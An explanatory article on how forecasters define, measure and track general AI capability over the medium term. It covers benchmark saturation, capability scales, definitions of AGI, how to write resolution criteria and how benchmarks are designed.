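# How forecasters define and track general AI capability over the medium term

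## What is being forecast and why it is hard to measure

A forecast of general AI capability estimates how well AI systems will perform at some future date across many kinds of mental work, rather than in one speciality such as chess. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Most of the forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A forecast about "frontier models in 2031" is therefore about whichever models are most capable then, regardless of who builds them or how they work.

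### How frontier models are built

Today's frontier models are large neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, often with images and audio, and the network learns patterns in this data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

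In post-training, developers then train the base model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which means rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power at the time of use but has brought large gains on hard problems.

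Finally, developers turn models into agents. They wrap a model in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and lets it plan, act, check the result and act again until it finishes a task.

A test result reflects a combination of model weights, surrounding software and the computing power spent on the answer, which complicates the phrase "what the model can do". Bengio and colleagues point out that a model's effective capability can rise after its initial development if someone gives it more computing power to work with. Two forecasters who disagree about the same model may therefore have different combinations in mind.

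### Benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for instance, has a core set of 300 mathematics problems that most people would find very hard. A model's score is the share it solves.

Developers also use benchmarks to guide their work. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. Forecasting a score therefore partly means forecasting how much effort companies will put into that test.

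### The medium term

The medium term is roughly two to ten years ahead, though niplav, a blogger who has analysed forecasting records, follows the researcher Luke Muehlhauser in putting mid-range forecasts at one to ten years. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, lists six possible criteria for defining the medium term: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. Baum calls AI near-term if it exists or has a clear path to being built, long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term if it falls between the two. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, define the middle range by AI's role in society, as the stage when AI has taken on functions larger than those of any present decision-maker but people still largely control it.

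For forecasting, it is better to define the medium term in calendar years than to use Baum's definition, under which the medium term ends when human-level AI arrives. Baum's definition rules out human-level AI arriving during the medium term, but people especially want forecasts to address questions such as whether it will arrive within ten years.

Baum also worries that the middle period could be a "dead zone", too opaque for people who care about present systems and too insignificant for people who care about eventual ones. Forecasters have a similar problem. Extrapolating from current products works for a few months at best. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by 5 March the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative to her (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). An argument that machines can eventually match human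 thought doesn't help forecasters choose between 2030 and 2036 either.

A benchmark chosen today for a forecast about 2034 will probably be saturated by then, meaning that the best models will score too near the ceiling for the benchmark to distinguish them. Solaiman and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half showed saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated.

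Evidence from other fields is mildly encouraging but applies poorly to AI. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997. They assume that predictability tends to fall as forecasts look further ahead, but at a variable rate. To give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, they chose things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons, whereas AI capability changes often. Muehlhauser found in a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy that many older long-range forecasts cannot be scored at all, because their wording is too vague or the data needed to check them are missing.

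### Why capability has no natural unit

Two accounts of AI progress appeared ten days apart in November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Stanford study which concluded that scaling, or building larger models with more computing power, is hitting limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Such claims are about the speed of progress, or about how much improvement a given investment produces. Settling them requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

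*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies measurement theory's distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales to AI. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for kelvins but not for degrees Celsius.

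Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no available measure gives an interval scale of AI capability, on which equal steps would mean equal differences in capability. A maths test score, for example, is linked to skill at answering maths questions, which is in turn linked to what people care about, being good at maths. Loose links are enough for a ranking, since whoever scores higher is probably better at maths. For equal differences in score to mean equal differences in ability, both links have to be almost exact. Sprinting comes close, because a 100-metre time is very nearly what people mean by "fast". In football, running speed has a good unit and helps a player, but running twice as fast does not make a player twice as good.

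A benchmark percentage is the simplest case. On FrontierMath, a gain of 20 points anywhere on the scale means 60 more problems solved. In an earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob asks whether such a jump would show that the model had become much better at mathematics or that it had picked up one skill that unlocked 60 rather similar problems. The score would be the same either way, because the spacing of the scale depends on which problems the designers happened to include. The practical value of a point also varies. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost never wrong, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative even with a low success rate.

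Pass-or-fail scoring loses still more information. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight AI agent benchmarks. In a new run of one of them, Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass results differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that the tests had discarded.

Head-to-head ratings look more promising. The best known is the Elo system from chess, which people also apply to chatbots by having users choose between two answers. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the probability that A wins, counting a draw as half a win, is

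P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, whether the players are beginners or champions. Elo is therefore an interval scale, but it measures the odds of beating an opponent, which are rarely the quantity of interest outside games. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, which puts her rating far above Bob's. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random, so the ratings will nearly coincide. Alice is 10% more productive in both cases, so the rating gap depends on how well the employer can detect differences as well as on how productive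 the applicants are.

The third measure is a capability index, a single number that a research group computes from a model's scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a leading example. Leaving refinements aside, it rests on the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

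The index's zero point and unit size are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch AI first computed the index and scores 150 now because Epoch AI changed the scale. This is harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The real difficulty is the spacing between scores, which depends on the choice of curve. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and models one, two and three units more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. The logistic curve therefore treats the rise from 50% to 73% as equal to the rise from 88% to 95%, whereas a straight line would make the first rise more than three times as large as the second. The two fit the benchmark data about equally well. Lewis cites a comparison in which the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line, clipped at top and bottom, accounted for 86.8%.

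Specialists describe such scores differently. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* uses a hypothetical score of this type as its example of an interval scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) relays the objection that one can stretch or squeeze the fitted abilities in any way that preserves their order and still have an equally valid model. The two positions are compatible because the intervals are meaningful once everyone accepts the curve, but accepting it is a convention. Even if the curve fit perfectly, the scores would measure only a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly.

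Using physical units does not remove the problem either. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete with a stated probability. It has a true zero, and Vaintrob counts it among the more natural metrics. But Lewis notes that if minutes were units of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

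### What survives the objection

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, from 100 to 110 to 120. Replacing every score x with 2^(x/10) gives an index that doubles every year. The first graph shows steady progress and the second shows exponential growth, yet they contain the same information. Both rank the models identically, give the same date for when any earlier model was first overtaken, and show one company trailing another by the same number of months. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order preserves these rankings and dates, but it can change whether progress appears to be getting faster or slower and whether one model appears twice as capable as another.

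Model rankings hold up fairly well when the benchmarks change. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch AI's ECI, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the order of closely matched models can depend on which problems are used. Vaintrob describes two of Google's Gemini 3 models, one of which solved about 60% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 5% of its hardest tier, while the other solved about 40% and 20%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight one gives the hardest problems. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) accordingly asks evaluators to state in advance what a higher score is meant to show.

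The sizes of gaps in capability can also be roughly compared without a unit. Lewis compares capability with democracy, which has no unit, though most people would agree that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Concrete predictions about security incidents, company revenue or unemployment, each in its own units, are the least affected by the problem. One reader replied to the post that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. That may be so, but people who quote the graphs often read the slopes literally. The choice of scale also affects future dates forecast by extending a line, though not past dates, because a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another. Only a record of successful predictions can justify preferring one scale for extrapolation.

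### Three different forecasts

People often run together three kinds of forecast that need different evidence.

Some forecasts predict a score on a named test. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave even odds that AI models would reach 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Anyone can check such a forecast by running the test, but it implies very little about what a model can do outside the test. Bengio and colleagues warn, for example, that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software.

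Forecasters also predict the dates of milestones, which are events in the world. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Lewis's objection doesn't apply to milestones, because they need no scale of capability, but they depend heavily on wording. In this case, a judge would have to decide how much help is "substantial".

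The arrival of a successor paradigm, meaning a new way of building AI, is a separate thing to forecast, because neither a test score nor a milestone reveals the method behind it. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the scenario where rapid progress continues, developers overcome present weaknesses either by extending existing approaches or through new algorithmic ideas, and the resulting systems are equally capable. So a forecaster can be confident about a milestone and have no view on the paradigm. It is also a common mistake to conclude that if scaling the present method is reaching its limits, someone will find a successor by a given year. Those limits would make a successor more desirable, but not necessarily easier to find.

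Forecasters first define general capability in a way that lets someone else judge the result. They then design benchmarks, watch for saturation, combine benchmarks into an index, measure capability by the length of tasks AI can complete, and check scores against real work. They can then fit and project a trend, model what drives progress, and consult experts, other forecasters and markets. To allow for a paradigm that does not exist yet, they must first define it. Finally, they score past forecasts, update their current ones, and judge what their methods can and cannot establish.

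## Defining general capability so that a forecast can be judged

The dates experts give for general AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" but 2116 for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable." An occupation is a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

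The usual name for the target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything. People define it in so many ways that the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, mostly avoids the term and uses narrower milestones. Any definition can mistakenly include AI systems that aren't general or exclude some that are.

### Imitating a person

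In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Forecasters prefer a harder version, the adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market question, resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". The market refers traders to rules by Matthew Barnett, under which the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI passes if at least half the judges pick one of those people as most likely to be the machine.

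The test captures breadth well, because a judge can raise any subject and developers cannot train for a fixed list of questions. But a conversation of an hour or two reveals little about whether a system could run a project for a month. The test is also likely to miss capable systems, because judges can recognize a machine that knows too much or answers too fast. In a reply to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post giving a forecasting group's estimates, one reader noted that judges might still find ways to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy.

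### Bundles of tests

A bundle combines several tests and requires one system to pass them all. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, set four criteria for a "single unified software system":

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots.
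- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". Metaculus also has a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which was still open in December 2026 with about 1,900 forecasters. According to the copy of its criteria on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a large set of questions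 from many fields, and pass a programming test.

Each part of a bundle is observable, and requiring one unified system rules out a collection of specialist programs. But a developer could still train one language model further on each task, including SAT problems, Winograd questions and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights would then handle every task, and the system might be no better at anything else. The tasks are also all short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to replace most office workers. The model car task creates the opposite problem, because an AI that outperformed every scientist would fail it until someone connected the AI to good enough robot hands.

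### Human abilities and levels of performance

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychometric theory that groups human mental abilities by how people's results on different tests vary together. The paper gives equal weight to ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

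The profile of scores is more useful than the total. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90% but be unable to learn a job by doing it. The theory is also based on differences between people, so it hardly captures abilities that all healthy adults have to much the same degree. A machine may lack one of these abilities, so it could score 100% and still have an important gap. A system could also score badly on memory or hearing but do nearly all office work by keeping notes and reading transcripts.

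*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" AGI performs at the "50th percentile of skilled adults" or above on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper places the ChatGPT of 2023 at a lower level, "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. These levels let forecasters describe progress without having to agree on a single threshold for AGI. But the paper does not fix the list of tasks, so a developer could claim a high level by choosing tasks its system does well, and a sceptic could argue for a lower one by insisting on obscure tasks.

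### Share of paid work

One forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as "AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". This is closer to what governments and employers want to know. A reader of the blog offered to bet on a related claim, about AI doing half of knowledge work, but wanted a clear definition of "knowledge work" and a promise that jobs created by 2030 would count.

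The second demand is important because the mix of jobs changes. Machines have already taken over nearly all the work of a few centuries ago, when most people farmed. A question writer can deal with this by fixing a base year and asking how many fewer human hours it would take to produce what people produced in, say, 2023, or a close substitute. Someone still has to decide what counts as a close substitute, for example whether an ordering screen in a restaurant replaces a waiter.

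A question about what AI is able to do can also resolve differently from one about what AI does. If the question counts jobs that AI has taken over, regulation, cost or habit can delay a Yes for years after a general system exists. If the question doesn't require a single system, thousands of narrow programs could together reach 90% even though none of them is general.

### An employer's choice

The AI Futures Project defines two of its milestones by the staffing choices a company would make. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the Automated Coder arrives when an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI help with coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and "rely solely on automated AI researchers"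 than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is instead defined by performance, as AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all ...".

An employer's preference combines quality, reliability and cost without a list of tasks, but it is nearly impossible to observe. The choice is between AI alone and people alone. People and AI together may do better than either, so a company could pass the milestone and keep every engineer, and forecasters can't use employment figures to tell whether it has passed. A company might also prefer to keep its people for legal reasons, or because it does not trust the AI with secrets. Neither the coder nor the researcher has to be general, since an AI could run an AI laboratory and be poor at law.

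The AI Futures Project replaces the preferences with technical definitions in its model. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Match, without human coders, what the company's coders would achieve without AI | 5% of the company's supply |
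| Superhuman AI Researcher | Show the research taste of a staff who are all as skilled as the company's best researcher, and qualify as an Automated Coder | 1% of the company's supply for research, besides the coder's 5% |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | As for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
| TED-AI | Be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Any tenth of those jobs at once on half of the country's AI computing power |
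| Artificial Superintelligence | Do the same jobs, exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | None given |

These definitions assume the AI is "dropped into" the present day, so future changes in jobs and staff don't affect whether it qualifies. But the milestones have changed between forecasts. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, an earlier forecast by some of the same people, used a "superhuman coder" that does its tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The Automated Coder has a weaker efficiency requirement, so the difference between the forecast dates for the two milestones partly reflects the change in definition. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses another target, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, and doesn't treat coding and research taste as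 separate skills. A percentage like this needs an agreed way of weighting tasks, especially if the last 1% delays all the other work.

### Writing resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and come away with different meanings, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give general advice on avoiding this, and a question about AI capability needs a few additions:

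1. **Say which systems count.** State whether the company must have released the system, which tools it may use, whether people may help it, and whether one set of weights must do every task.
2. **Set a cost limit.** Without one, a system that spends a million dollars on an answer counts the same as one that spends a cent.
3. **Give a date, a time zone and any conditions.** Say whether the date applies to the system's existence, its announcement or the test. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stated that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, after some of its forecasters had assumed this and its documents had implied otherwise. If governments slow AI down, nobody can score such a forecast directly.
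4. **Name a source** that will probably still publish in the resolution year.
5. **Add a fallback** in case the source or the test disappears.
6. **Work through edge cases,** such as a system that passes in a private demonstration, and write down the verdict for each.
7. **Name the judge.** Metaculus lets only its own administrators resolve questions, and normally rejects any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes.

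A final check is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", in which the writer imagines putting the question to someone who can see the future and asks whether that person could give a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because even someone who could see the future would not know what counts as a goal. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several specific ones.

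### How questions fail

In Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, 72 forecasters together gave a 33% chance that AI would make significant progress on the challenge that year. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody received a score. Until April 2023, Metaculus used that label both when the facts were unclear and when the facts were clear but an assumption behind the question had failed, so readers can't tell from the label alone which problem occurred. Metaculus now uses "Annulled" for the second case.

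The Winograd test also shows that a clear result can mislead. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. The test's designers wanted problems that a system could solve only by understanding them. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that systems using statistics from large collections of text have done far better on the test than anyone anticipated. A system can therefore meet the 90% criterion in the "weakly general" question without the understanding that the test was meant to detect.

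Forecasting questions that rely on a contest can be hard to resolve if the contest stops. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous". The "weakly general" question refers only to a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it can still be resolved without the contest. But Metaculus's administrators have had to work out from old transcripts what type of test that was.

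Ordinary words can also make a forecast hard to judge. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. *Best practices for question writing* lists other problems, including "trivial pathways", by which an event satisfies a question's wording but not its intent. Metaculus's "general AI" question has such a pathway, because a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria is enough to resolve it, without a demonstration.

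Such failures are fairly common even when experienced people write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For the paper, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions and an expert checked 100 of them. Three had to be annulled because data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting data, and two sources did not publish the required figures. Those questions covered less than three months, and a source is surely more likely to disappear over ten years.

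### Resolution councils

No source will ever publish an answer to some important questions, such as what share of 2023's work AI could do in 2035. For these, the question writer can appoint a group of people, called a resolution council, to judge the answer. Forecasters then predict what the council's best estimate will be on a given date. Metaculus's "general AI" question provides for a small council of this kind. If no demonstration or developer's statement settles the question, its author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote.

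If a council resolves the question, the writer can state its purpose briefly and leave the details until people know what the AI systems look like. But forecasters then have to predict the opinion of a few people, who may retire, change their minds or join an AI company before the resolution date. The writer can reduce this risk by publishing the rule for replacing members, barring people with a financial interest, and having the council rule on a few invented cases at the start so that forecasters can see how it reasons. A council works best for filling gaps in written criteria. If it also has to decide what general capability means, the question still lacks a definition.

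### Choosing questions worth asking

A forecasting question can be clear but uninformative. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each participant first gave a probability for an "ultimate question", whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. An event could depend on a previous one, so the events formed a branching tree.

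The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. From these numbers the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which depends on how far the answer should be expected to move a forecaster. In simplified form,

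expected shift = P(E) × |P(U given E) − P(U)| + P(not E) × |P(U given not E) − P(U)|,

where U is the ultimate event and E the earlier one. Suppose a forecaster gives U a 10% chance. An event with a 1% chance that would raise this to 50% has an expected shift of 0.8 percentage points. An event with a 40% chance that would raise it only to 16% has an expected shift of 4.8 points, six times as much.

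McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview-based questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative. Questions about famous capability milestones scored low. One about a well-known bet on the Turing test reached 0.27% of the maximum possible value and one about human–machine parity reached 0.14%, compared with 6.34% for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths.

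That ranking applies only to extinction and reflects the views of eight rather sceptical people. The experts in the study put more weight on advanced capabilities. The method is easier to apply to other questions than the results are. For example, someone forecasting capability could make TED-AI by 2036 the ultimate question and look for events in 2028 that would change the estimate. But the method takes a lot of work, and no one yet knows whether forecasters will change their minds as they said they would, because the questions only start to resolve in 2030.

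### A worked example

Forecasters have to define "generally capable" before anyone can judge the claim "AI will be generally capable by 2030". Similarly, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write its own precise version of Anthropic's prediction to say what would make it false.

The word "by" is ambiguous, since "by 2030" can include or exclude the year 2030, and "generally capable" needs one of the definitions above. Share of paid work is a good choice because it is broad and close to what people care about, and using a sample of real assignments avoids waiting for companies to adopt the technology. The question could then read: "Will an AI system on sale to the public on 31 December 2030 match experienced professionals in at least 80 of 100 remote occupations?" Its criteria would be as follows.

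- **Tasks:** The question includes a fixed list of US occupations that people did entirely by computer in 2026. In January 2031 a named testing organisation draws 100 of them by lot. For each, professionals with at least five years' experience supply three unpublished assignments, each taking one to five working days.
- **Marking:** Another such professional also does each assignment. Three graders from the occupation compare the two results without knowing which is which. The AI matches the occupation if most graders find its work at least as good on two or more of the three assignments.
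- **System:** The council chooses up to five systems to test. Each must use one set of weights and one set of surrounding software, unchanged since 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2030. It may use the web and run copies of itself, but no person may help it.
- **Cost:** At public prices, the AI's work on an assignment may cost no more than the professional's pay for it.
- **Source and fallback:** The organisation's published report decides the result. If it has not published one by the end of 2031, the council appoints another organisation under the same rules. If there is still no report by the end of 2032, the council annuls the question, because a missing test is not evidence that AI lacks the ability.
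- **Judge:** A council of three named people, with named substitutes, decides disputes by majority. It may interpret the rules but may not change the thresholds.

The writer can check the draft by giving it, along with a dozen invented outcomes, to two people who have not discussed it. If a company announces a brilliant system in 2029 but never sells it, both should answer No, unless another system passes. If the only system to match 83 occupations costs three times as much as the professionals, both should also answer No. Wherever they differ, the wording needs more work. Some disagreement will remain. When Bosse and colleagues had two copies of the same AI model, with identical instructions, resolve their 1,499 questions, the copies disagreed on 70.

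The test's result is imprecise even when people agree on it. With a sample of 100 occupations, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so a system that could match professionals in exactly 80% of all the listed occupations would pass only about half the time. The professionals' side of the comparison alone also takes between 300 and 1,500 working days. This is a large part of why forecasters so often rely on benchmarks, which anyone can run again in an afternoon.

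## Designing a benchmark and telling when it has saturated

Benchmark designers must choose which work to sample, how wide a range of difficulty to cover, whom to compare the models with, how to grade answers, whether to keep the questions secret, and how much money a model may spend and how much software it may use. These choices largely determine what a score means and how long the benchmark stays useful.

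Three current benchmarks use very different tasks. The researcher François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in more than a hundred subjects. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that were unsolved when they were added.

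### Which work to sample

A benchmark designer can sample work that people value or invent tasks that nobody does outside the test. Scores on valued work are easier to interpret, but the models' training data usually contain a lot of similar material, so it is hard to tell skill from recall. ARC-AGI uses invented tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The puzzles therefore require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting. However, nobody needs an ARC puzzle solved, so someone still has to show that skill at the puzzles carries over to other work.

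Open Problems tests models on problems that mathematicians already wanted solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board checked that each was notable enough. Even in the lowest of four tiers, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A correct answer is new mathematics, so it is valuable regardless of what it implies about the model's other abilities.

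Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a program can check. Most require finding a particular object or algorithm. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a computer can check one in moments. This restriction skews the benchmark towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at problems of this kind. If so, the results will overstate progress in mathematics as a whole.

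Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam from their own fields, so it is much broader than the other two. But answering short exam questions is a small part of an expert's work. Benchmarks built from paid assignments are closer to that work but cost much more per task.

### How wide a range of difficulty

For each benchmark it tracks, Epoch AI plots the expected score against a model's general capability. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates similar models well but soon saturates. If the curve is shallow, the benchmark covers a wider range of capability and lasts longer, but at any given date many of its questions are too easy or too hard to separate the models people are comparing.

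The four tiers of FrontierMath's original problem set run from undergraduate to research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and they stayed hard for AI for only a few months. Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of the launch announcement, gives a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the model. The launch score alone would have given a forecaster almost no information about how soon the benchmark would saturate, because very different models all score close to zero on a test that is too hard for them.

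### Human baselines

A human baseline gives readers something to compare a score with and exposes tasks that are impossible or badly worded. ARC Prize tests its games on people under controlled conditions and reports that people can solve all of them. It also counts their moves, which allows a finer comparison. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A human score of 100% may be well above what an average person would get, because different people may have solved different games.

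Human baselines for expert work take a long time to collect. At five hours a problem, one attempt at all 338 FrontierMath problems would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, and no mathematician knows all the fields involved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues) leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation, partly because researchers measure them inconsistently. It also points out that a benchmark is still useful after models pass human level if it shows differences between them. Open Problems has a built-in human baseline, since mathematicians have tried its problems and failed to solve them.

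### Automatic or human grading

Automatic grading is cheap and applies the same standard to every model. In FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. But a lucky guess earns the same point as a sound argument, and the grading program can be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault from January 2026. After Epoch AI re-graded old answers to a single problem, those from five versions of OpenAI's models were marked correct. Tier 4 had about 50 problems at the time, so each was worth about two percentage points.

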